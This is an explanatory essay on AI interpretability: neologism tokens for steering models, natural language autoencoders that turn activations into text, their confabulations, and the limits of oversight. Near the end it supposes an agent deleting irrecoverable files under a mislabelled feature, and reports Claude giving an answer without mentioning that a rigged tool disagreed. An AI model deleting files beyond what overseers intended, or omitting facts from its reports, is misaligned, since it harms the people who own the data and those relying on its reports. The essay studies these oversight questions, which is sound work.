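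Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained more general networks on simulated orbits without that help. The networks predicted the orbits very accurately, but a formula fitted to the forces that one of them implied made no physical sense. The formula might still be a good description of the network, if the network was relying on a patchwork of shortcuts instead of a law.

The two aims can also conflict when the formula is good. Cranmer and colleagues (2020) fitted a formula to a network that had learned how dark matter clumps together in simulations, and the formula predicted unfamiliar cases better than the network did. This makes the formula more useful to an astronomer, but because it disagrees with the network on those cases, it is not a reliable guide to what the network would do there.

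### Whether people still need words

Someone could object that a formula explains nothing until a person puts it into words. The symbols a, b and c mean nothing to a reader who doesn't know that they are two inputs and a possible answer. The problem is worse when a machine chooses the variables. In 2025 Fang and colleagues presented AI-Newton, a program that proposes its own quantities to describe experiments in mechanics. It found Newton's second law and the conservation of energy from 46 simulated experiments, without being given the concepts of mass or energy. But physicists could identify one of its variables as mass only because they noticed that it behaved like mass. If it had matched nothing they knew, they would have had a correct law containing a quantity they couldn't identify.

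The best reply is that people can run and check a formula or program without understanding it in this sense. Nanda and colleagues could replace 433 units with their formula and see whether the network still worked, and the result didn't depend on how anyone interpreted "dial". A person with a calculator could use the same formula to predict the network's answer to any sum. That is enough for a prediction or reconstruction test. But this doesn't help if the program is as large as the network.

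Words are better for predicting what happens in cases nobody has calculated. A reader who knows only that Llama adds first and then converts the total to a month can guess that it will have trouble when the total exceeds 12, because the conversion is harder there. Feucht and colleagues found that, for shifts of up to a year, most of its mistakes were on questions where the answer passes December. The formulas for the 28 units describe the addition in far more detail but don't cover the conversion.

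Researchers have used both names and formulas. They named the method for modular addition the "Clock". Nguyen could then call the method for multiplication the "Discrete-Log Clock" and expect other specialists to understand roughly how it works. The name can be short because anyone who wants the details can read the formula.

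## New words for machine concepts

"Clock" works as a name because a specialist who wants the details can look up the formula behind it. Nobody has such a formula for most of what a large model learns, but names might still help people discuss and control it. In a position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should invent words for this purpose, because existing words encourage them to see familiar concepts in the machine whether or not they are there. They treat understanding AI as a communication problem in which each side has concepts that the other needs to learn.

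They don't expect better models to converge on people's concepts. A model that outperforms people can do something people don't know how to do, so progress is more likely to widen the gap between machine and human concepts. This gives people a reason to learn from machines, but a new combination of existing words could still be enough to express what people learn.

### How general a word should be

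According to Hewitt and colleagues, a successful new word, or neologism, is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. People would almost never reuse a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table. "Thing" applies to everything, so a listener learns very little from it. "Doomscroll" is fairly precise and "vibe" is vague, but both are informative enough, and apply often enough, to have survived. The learner must also be able to understand the concept. This standard is hard to apply in advance, because a word's usefulness becomes clear only when people keep using it.

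They tried the idea on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with new words for two human concepts, one of which was the length of a response. They replaced "Ensure" in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words" with a new word, which they trained on answers of the right length to 700 questions. On new questions, Gemma never met the length requirement with the ordinary wording, whether it was 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. It met the requirement much more often with the new word.

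The researchers trained the other word, for diversity, on series of answers in which a stronger model had tried to make each answer different from the ones before. Then they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of hitting the right number within 10 guesses and more than 99% within 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even with 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied and raised its chances substantially.

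The comparisons favour the new words, because only those were trained on examples. They show that one trained word can change a model's behaviour, but length and variety are concepts people already had.

### Teaching a model a new word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests the method more thoroughly on a newer model, Gemma-3-4B. A language model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers called its embedding. To teach the model a word for flattery, the researchers add a token, say "~flattery", and give it a copy of an unrelated word's embedding. They add "Give me a ~flattery answer" to each of 700 questions, have a stronger model write flattering answers, and pair each one with an ordinary answer. Training then changes only the new embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is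 absent.

Training tries to reduce the loss

loss = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

Here c is the change in the flattering answer's log-probability since training began, r is the same quantity for the ordinary answer, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the model for favouring the flattering answer over the ordinary one. The second is necessary because a model can do that while making both answers less likely. With β at 0.2, c = 5 and r = −5 give a loss of 0.44. If c = −5 and r = −15, the difference is still 10, but the loss is 1.44. In early experiments without the second term, both kinds of answer became less likely, and the model's writing deteriorated badly.

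The model learns the word only from examples of flattering answers, without a definition, but it can often describe what the word does. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. They either ask the model for synonyms or ask it twelve questions, such as what ~flattery responses are like, supplying the first few words of each reply. Another model, Gemini, then condenses the twelve replies into one instruction.

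A fluent description could easily be wrong, so a plug-in evaluation puts it in place of the new word and measures whether the model's answers change in the same way. The score is the share of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training answers that the description or new word closes. For example, for a new word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences by default and 1.9 with the word, while the training answers averaged 1.2. The word therefore closed 41.0 sentences of a 41.7-sentence gap, or 98%.

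| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal with an excuse | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

New words also worked for narrower concepts, such as references to islands or payments. On four of five of these concepts, the answers scored about as well as the training data or better.

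### What the descriptions get wrong

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, but a high score doesn't mean that a description is accurate. The training data for wrong answers came from an instruction to be factually wrong, fatally flawed or otherwise incorrect. Gemini instead summarised Gemma's replies as an instruction to give a random word or string of characters and no complete sentences. A judge rates the resulting answers as very wrong, which is why the description scored 127%, but a reader of the description would expect gibberish rather than a plausible false answer. The plug-in evaluation measures how much of the concept appears in the answers, so two quite different behaviours can get the same score.

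The descriptions may also not come entirely from the model's reports about the word. Gemma's replies about the word for frequent "like" described a style that focuses on individual elements, but used "like" repeatedly in many sentences. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected this habit directly from the replies, as a person could have done by reading a few of them.

Many of the synonyms seem to come from the new word's initial embedding. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Training the same word from several starting points would show which synonyms reflect the concept.

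### A "lack" answer

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, it made up an explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Its synonyms included "no", "absence" and "lack". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the research, the team had hoped for words like "short" or "concise" and took this for a failure.

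They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When they asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe with the phrase added, the recipe read "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The phrase also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people would consider unrelated but that produces the same behaviour in the model. The match is only partial, since the new word itself cut answers to 1.9 sentences. But *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that "lack" describes the concept better than "single-sentence" in one respect. Gemma writes in the same clipped tone when asked for a "lack" answer as it does with the new word, but not when asked in plain English for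 a single sentence.

The oddness of the request can't be the whole explanation, because the effect depends on the particular word. "Give me a record answer" is just as odd, but Gemma's answers to it averaged 42.8 sentences, almost the same as with no request. "Give me a text answer" cut the average to 17.7, although "text" doesn't suggest brevity to most people. So "lack" is not the only word with an effect on Gemma that you wouldn't predict from its definition.

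English has no settled meaning for "a lack answer", so any reader has to guess, and a person might also guess that it means a bare one. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemma misunderstands "lack" in an ordinary sentence. Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense that the word was unrelated to brevity. A better check would be to show people the phrase and ask whether it calls for a long or short answer, much as psychologists asked people to guess how networks had labelled strange images. Without that test, there is stronger evidence that "lack" makes models brief than that people would interpret the phrase differently.

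The example still calls for caution about descriptions that models write. A description can change a model's behaviour for reasons that have little to do with what a person understands by it. The plug-in evaluation would count such a description as a success, because it tests descriptions by giving them to a model.

### Whether ordinary English would do as well

One objection to new words is that existing words already combine without limit. If every thought can be expressed in a sentence, as Katz held, new words add nothing to what people can express. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but defend new words as shorter and easier to combine. How much these advantages matter depends on how well a plain description works.

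Plain English must work quite well for the concepts in the table, because English instructions produced the training data. The flattering answers, for example, came from a model told, "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible." An experiment that starts from an English instruction for a concept can't show that English lacks that concept.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with English instructions on the open model Mistral 7B. The model's answers averaged 303 words by default, 53 with a new word for short answers and 55 with the English instruction. A new word for answers suited to schoolchildren closed 69% of the gap, while the instruction closed 86%. When asked to describe this second word, the model occasionally made up others, such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues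 suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word, so they may not be names for machine concepts.

New words compare better with existing ones when the model has learned a term but not how to apply it. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new word for "recasting", in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. If a child says "she like reading", the teacher might reply, "She likes reading. What kind of books does she enjoy reading?" They trained the new word's embedding on eight definitions of recasting, with the new word in place of the term, rather than on examples of such replies. They then had Llama 3.1 8B respond to 306 answers by Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained mistakes.

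| Instruction to the model | Recast an answer with a mistake | Corrected an answer without one |
|---|---|---|
| None about mistakes | 23% | 8% |
| The word "recasting" | 17% | 70% |
| "Recasting" plus the eight definitions | 94% | 90% |
| The new word | 62% | 54% |

The existing word mostly led the model to correct mistakes openly. The definitions taught it to recast, but it then "corrected" nearly everything and asked the required follow-up question only 63% of the time, compared with 98% for the new word. This supports the claim that a short word can be more practical than a long description, at least for a small model that struggles with long instructions. But new words don't always have an advantage. When the same model was told not to produce "hallucinations" (made-up answers), the ordinary word worked about as well as a new one, and in both cases the model mainly declined to answer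 more often.

Sastre and Rosá also found a limit to how much information one embedding can store. They trained the embedding of a new word on a 35-page article about an invented tower in Montevideo. The model learned that the word meant a famous tower in that city, but produced names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. A word trained on the article about the Eiffel Tower worked much better, because the model had already learned the facts and the embedding only had to refer to them.

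If learned words are to work like ordinary words, they should combine with others. When Park and colleagues asked for an answer that was both short and suited to children, the two new words together closed 84.5% of the gap in length but only 23% of the gap in suitability. When Hewitt and colleagues trained each word in a variety of sentences instead of one, their average score on requests involving two concepts rose from 52% to 76%.

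Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, went further and trained a new word for "and". They first trained separate tokens for behaviours that a computer can check, such as answering in German or in 70–90 words, and then trained a token to join them. On combinations the joining token hadn't been trained on, the open model Qwen3-8B produced both behaviours 76.9% of the time with that token, 66.4% with an ordinary "and" between the same behaviour tokens, and 71.8% with plain English instructions. On six other models, the tokens and the English instructions scored within three percentage points of each other. Combining the tokens with English instructions gave the best result on six of the seven models, so the tokens seem to supplement English rather than replace it.

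### What people can learn from such words

A word that a model can use may not help people understand the concept behind it. In Mistral, a new word is a list of 4,096 numbers, but a person sees only a label and can use it to get simpler answers without knowing how the model determines what is simple. To learn the model's concept, people would need examples and practice, as the grandmasters had with their puzzles, or a description they could trust. The experiments with new words have mostly measured how models behave, not whether people get better at predicting that behavior.

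Most of the words also carry concepts from people to machines. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues made one attempt in the other direction, with a word for answers that Gemma 2B rates highly. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 questions and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers trained the word to favour the highest-rated answer over the lowest, then used it to ask for answers that were "extremely" good or "extremely not" good. Gemma rated the "extremely" good answers 3.8 on average and the "extremely not" good ones 3.2. The difference is modest, though Gemma gives most answers a 4.

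When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. A person could learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low marks, which the original ratings already showed. The new word made the preference easy to demonstrate but didn't reveal anything that was otherwise hard to find.

The later paper includes a word for a concept that is harder to put into English, namely answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples instead. The word conveyed one model's standard to another, but the experiment tested only whether Gemma could meet that standard, so people still didn't know what makes Gemini assign a high probability to an answer.

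Directions that researchers had already named provide a more informative case. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, researchers had found a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by comparing the model's activations on sycophantic and ordinary answers. Adding this direction to the activations made the model sycophantic. To find out what the direction represented in the model, researchers trained a new word on the answers it gave with the direction added, then asked it to define the word. The model mainly described warmth, and the synonyms it gave were "crush", "smitten", "fascinated", "head-over-heels" and "heart-fluttering".

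If the direction stands for warmth, answers that are warm but not sycophantic should also score highly on it. The researchers asked the model for such answers, and they did score highly, although another model rated their sycophancy at 55 out of 100, compared with 89 for the sycophantic answers. A direction for "evil" gave a clearer result. The model described the corresponding word as mostly dread, and answers that were full of dread but not evil scored about as high on the direction as the evil ones, even though their rating for evil was 19 rather than 93. Using that direction to detect evil would therefore cause false alarms on gloomy but harmless text.

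The definitions depended on the training answers. When the researchers trained the word for evil on answers the model gave when simply asked to be evil, without the direction, the word seemed to mean just "evil". The warm answers were also still fairly sycophantic, so "warmth" may be only part of what the first direction represents. But the model's definitions did help people find a mistake in their own labels, and they could check it without trusting the model's definitions. People needed the new words only to question the model, and could state what they had learned using the existing words "warmth" and "dread".

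## Translating activations into text and back

Researchers learned that a supposed direction for evil mostly represented dread, but they first had to choose the direction and then train a new word for it. Natural language autoencoders need neither step. One model reads a whole activation and writes a short text about it, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training aims to make the rebuilt activation match the original.

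*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Anthropic's Claude models. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a very similar method that Chalnev developed independently.

### How the round trip works

Both halves of the system start as copies of the model under study. The first half, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. It generates four or five short passages. The second half, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the passages, and a learned set of weights maps its activation at the last token to an estimate of the original activation.

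According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Training therefore reduces the loss

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their units. The researchers first scale all activations to the same length. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), because nobody can adjust a text by tiny amounts as they can a weight. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with smaller errors more likely.

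The size of the loss means little by itself, so researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose a layer has two units, and their values are (3, 1) for one input and (1, 3) for another. The average activation is (2, 2), and the squared distance of each activation from it is 1 + 1 = 2. If the reconstructions are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), each has a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the score is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Squaring makes the reconstructions look closer than they are. With a score of 0.75, the error is still half as large as the error from guessing the average every time.

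Training doesn't work if both halves start as plain copies, because the verbalizer has never processed an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this initial training, the score was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

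Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study. Each tenfold increase in the number of training steps added about the same amount to the score. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The loss does not reward readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even though their scores rose. A penalty for moving too far from the warm start's style helps prevent this. So the descriptions are in English because Claude's summaries were, not because English turned out to be the best way to encode an activation.

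### How much 150 tokens can carry

A short text can't specify every digit of an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that an activation has 3,584 units in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that several of the later studies used. At 16 bits per unit, a common precision for such models, the activation takes up 3,584 × 16 = 57,344 bits. A typical limit for a description is 150 tokens. Qwen's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, which is fewer than 2¹⁸, so each token can carry at most 18 bits and the whole description at most 150 × 18 = 2,700 bits. The activation is about 21 times that size.

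Both figures are upper bounds. An activation probably holds far fewer useful bits, because small changes to a vector often make no difference. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* covers systems that work in the opposite order, turning text into a vector and then back into text. One of them, Meta's SONAR, encodes a paragraph as 1,024 numbers and recovers nearly the same paragraph from them. The review's author reports in a comment that the recovered text began to break down only when random noise reached about half the size of the vector.

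A readable description also carries far fewer than 2,700 bits, because English is predictable. If each token were a choice among 16 equally likely options, it would carry 4 bits, and 150 tokens would carry 600.

The gap between the bounds doesn't show how much a description has to leave out, because the units don't vary independently. If they did, and each followed a normal distribution with the same variance, a standard result in information theory implies that a score of 0.70 would need at least ½ × log₂(1 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.87 bits per unit. The total would be about 3,100 bits, more than 150 tokens can carry. Yet a system limited to 150 tokens has reached 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B, so that model's activations must be much more regular than independent units would be, and the reconstructor can learn the regularities.

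One reason for the regularity is that every activation comes from a text. As Denamganaï points out, the model's weights and the text so far determine the activation exactly. If the text is only 100 tokens long, a verbalizer could quote it, and a reader with a copy of the model could recover the activation perfectly without learning anything about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on texts too long to quote in full, but their descriptions sometimes repeat whole sentences.

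A description can score well by quoting only part of the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for another model, Qwen3-8B, that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It scored 0.64. Scores for different models and layers aren't strictly comparable, but 0.64 is a better baseline than 0 for judging a description, since most of a score of 0.7 could come from the last few words.

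### Evidence that the words carry meaning

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, such as one that stores information in the order of the points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the effect didn't grow during training. A code that depended on exact English wording would not have survived translation. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially, but shortening them removes content as well as wording.

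The researchers also edited descriptions to check whether the model's behaviour would change to match. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the second, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the model's activation at that one token. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

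The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). The edited description also contains the word "mouse", so the push might simply make that word more likely without depending on any plan. When the researchers replaced the model's whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement worked on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

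A second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation and added the resulting difference to the activation. Odd answers became more common, while a random change to the activation had less effect. The edit replaced only the idea of reward, so it couldn't have worked by promoting a particular answer.

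The setup was fragile, however. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the experiment didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also suggest a weaker interpretation, that the push may have acted like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The model could follow such an instruction whether or not the original activation represented a belief about rewards.

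Researchers can also test descriptions of activations against facts they already know. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B essays by native speakers of nine languages and asked it to name each writer's native language. They then asked again, replacing each essay with descriptions of a few of the activations that the model had produced while reading it. They did the same for the period in which a book was written and the age of a blogger. They worded each question in 32 ways, and with nearly all of these wordings the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. The descriptions apparently expressed information that was in the activations but that the model couldn't report when asked.

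*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used a verbalizer to describe activations made by adding and subtracting other activations, as in the textbook analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". The descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. No text had produced these combined activations, so the verbalizer couldn't have succeeded just by guessing the text behind them.

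Even a correct description may contain information that the activation doesn't, because the verbalizer is a full language model that can do its own reasoning. If it can infer from an activation that the text was "4 × 7 =", it can compute 28 while writing, whether or not the model under study had done so. Chalnev acknowledges this problem, as do Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

### False details

The descriptions also contain many false specific claims, which researchers call confabulations. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. Chalnev found the same pattern in a description that kept the structure of a problem but got the details wrong, turning Alice giving apples to Bob into Sarah giving away marbles.

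Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check claims about the input text, and found that broad claims were true more often than specific ones. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places and things and 24% of claims about other details. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject of the text. A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers look for repeated themes rather than rely on single statements.

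The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although false claims might be expected to make the activation harder to rebuild. On average, deleting a true claim did raise the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that was close to the subject also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. "Sarah gives away marbles" may help the reconstructor because it is close to the truth, in which case the loss does little to train the verbalizer to write "a girl gives away some objects" instead.

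Later versions reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. When they used it only for a short final phase, accuracy rose substantially and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer, although they less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports a similar result for names in descriptions of Qwen 3.6-27B's activations. A fact-checking reward made the names more accurate while keeping the information that the reconstructor needs. The post covers one model and counts only exact matches with the text, but it suggests that many of the verbalizer's false names are unnecessary because true words could give the reconstructor the same information.

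### A system trained on false descriptions

In mid-2026, researchers tested how much the method depends on Claude's summaries. They trained several systems for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code and changed only the summaries used in the warm start. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to everything. Because the sentence never varied, it used up tokens without giving any information about the activation, and it disappeared completely within the first 12% of reinforcement learning.

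In the most revealing version, the researchers asked Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. But Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. After training, another model judged how many of the claims in new descriptions were true of the text, giving partial credit for partly correct ones.

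| | Warm start on Claude's best guesses | Warm start on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Score after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The system that started on false statements ended with nearly the same score as the ordinary system, though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more plausible but made the ordinary system's claims much less plausible. Denamganaï concludes from these figures that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself produce descriptions that a reader can take at face value.

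The researchers offered two possible explanations. The first is that a few true details account for most of the score. Both systems usually named the last token correctly, and earlier research had found that the final passage of a description, which is about that token, matters far more to the reconstruction than the rest. A system trained to write only that passage scored 0.67, which fits the finding that a reconstructor can reach 0.64 from the last 12 tokens alone.

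The second explanation is that the false claims are consistent. If texts about textiles regularly lead to false claims about Portuguese villages, the reconstructor can learn to treat mentions of Portuguese villages as a sign of textiles. A person who read the same description would be misled. Both explanations could be true, but the result for the final passage supports only the first.

These results come from one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic used. Even the ordinary system made a far smaller share of true claims than the one for Opus 4.6, although the Opus 4.6 system had the lower score, 0.61. The comparison is rough because the texts and judges differed, but it shows that the score is a poor guide to accuracy.

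### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain such results by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing what it does. The loss measures how close the reconstruction is to the original activation, regardless of whether the description is true. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. Replacing the second part with the false claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would change the loss only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

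They prefer tests that change something in the model and check whether it behaves as the description predicts. The experiments with "mouse" and "penalty" partly meet this standard, but they tested only a few descriptions. The experiment in which researchers deleted individual claims covered only claims about the input text, not claims that the model is planning or deciding something.

Denamganaï proves a related point. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "dog" and "invoice" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions and the score would stay the same, but a person would read about invoices whenever the model was processing text about dogs. The same holds for any reversible change to the meanings of words, so even a perfect score can't guarantee that a human reader will understand the descriptions correctly. The proof shows only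 that this could happen, and the results for paraphrase and translation suggest that trained systems mostly use words in their normal senses.

Denamganaï then tested how much a reader can learn from the descriptions. For each of 96 conversations, a model wrote short, true accounts and false versions with one or two claims changed. Another model had to pick the true account from up to nine, using only the description of an activation near the end of the conversation. Some accounts are easy to pick out whatever the evidence, so Denamganaï also ran the test with a description from the wrong conversation as a baseline. The right description closed 12% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B in a similar test. When the reader had the transcript instead of a description, it closed more than 90% of the gap.

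Descriptions were much more useful when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, and most methods then closed well over half of the gap for Qwen. The descriptions therefore make it fairly easy to tell which conversation an activation came from, but they seldom show whether a specific claim about that conversation is true. The verbalizer may be only part of the cause, because a general-purpose probe on the activation itself also recovered little of the detail that separated true accounts from false ones, and one activation may not retain everything in a conversation.

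A high reconstruction score shows that a short English text can identify an activation fairly closely, and the results for translation and edited descriptions show that the ordinary meanings of the words contribute to this. But the score measures how well the text works with a reconstructor that can draw on the model's own weights. A person has only what the text says, and much of that may be false. The score is therefore much weaker evidence that language can explain activations to people than that it can identify them.

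### What the missing part might be

Scores of 0.6 to 0.8 leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of it may be noise that the model never uses, like the part that the formula missed in the small network that added numbers on dials. But the score counts useless variation the same as variation that the model needs, so even a small part of the variance could matter a great deal. Researchers could test how much the unexplained part matters by replacing a language model's activations with the reconstructions and measuring how much worse its predictions get.

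Some of the missing information is ordinary and would be easy to put into words. Chalnev took activations from Qwen3-8B at the end of arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =". When the answer had two digits, none of the descriptions contained it. Only 52% contained the correct first digit, partly by luck, because the verbalizer tended to write the same few numbers whatever the problem. A linear probe recovered the first digit every time. A probe could also identify the language of a text with 99.5% accuracy, while a reader of the descriptions managed 50.7%, which is close to guessing. Adding texts in other languages to the training data raised the reader's accuracy to 78.5%.

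Denamganaï found a comparable gap for a fact about the model's own processing. Some prompts contained a hint about the answer to a question, and a probe could often detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the model's answer. Readers recovered little of this information from the descriptions. "The hint changed the answer" is a simple English sentence, so a lack of words can't explain why it was missing.

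Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a description may omit useful information. The activation may not contain it, the verbalizer may not yet have learned to report it, or reporting it may not improve the reconstruction enough to justify the space. They found signs of the third problem during training. Descriptions became better at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem, then got worse at both while the reconstructions kept improving. Information can also be in another layer. In some models trained to keep a word secret, the descriptions revealed the word more reliably when the activation came from an earlier layer, and a version that read 28 layers at once did better on those words than one that read a single layer.

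Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that activations also contain "unverbalizable" information, which no description could convey. They call this speculative, and these experiments can't show how much of it there is. Researchers found the missing digits, languages and hints with probes, which detect only what people can already name. To find something inexpressible, they would have to subtract the reconstruction from the activation, search the remainder without using labels, and show that the model uses what they find. They would then have to try seriously to describe it and fail. One verbalizer's failure would not be enough, because a longer description or better training might convey it.

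## What oversight can do with concepts nobody can describe

Nobody has shown that a model relies on information that words can't convey, but people who oversee AI systems have to judge whether a system is safe before that question is settled, using the descriptions they have now. An overseer who reads only descriptions misses whatever they leave out. A familiar word that almost fits a machine concept is a subtler danger, because it is right so often that nobody has a reason to question it, and the cases where it is wrong may be the ones that matter.

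Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) deletes old files from a company's computers. Researchers look at 1,000 files and find a feature in the agent that is active for 996 of them. They label it "a backup exists", but the feature is active when nobody would complain about losing the file. The label usually fits because 990 of the files have backups, and nobody would complain about losing those. Of the other ten, four belong to current staff, who would complain, and six belong to people who have left the company and would not complain.

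The label correctly predicts whether the feature is active for 994 of the 1,000 files. An overseer who trusts it might let the agent delete any file that activates the feature, and the agent would then destroy six of the ten files that nobody can restore. Checking the label on 50 randomly chosen files would have a 73% chance of missing all six.

The English phrase "nobody would complain" describes what this feature tracks, and researchers could find the mistake in its label by testing the label on files without backups. If the feature tracked something with no short description, the same test would still show that the label was wrong, but the researchers would have no better label to replace it with.

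A description that nearly fits can also cause a false alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool disagreed. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception, which suggests a plan to mislead the user, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. A separate analysis of the network's features indicated that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool, and that this influenced its answer more than the tool's result did. The researchers concluded that the activation registered the discrepancy and that Claude had not planned to deceive anyone.

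### Getting a model to report what it knows

People can check a label this way only if they know the right answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a model to report what it knows when people don't know the answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, has worked on the problem ever since.

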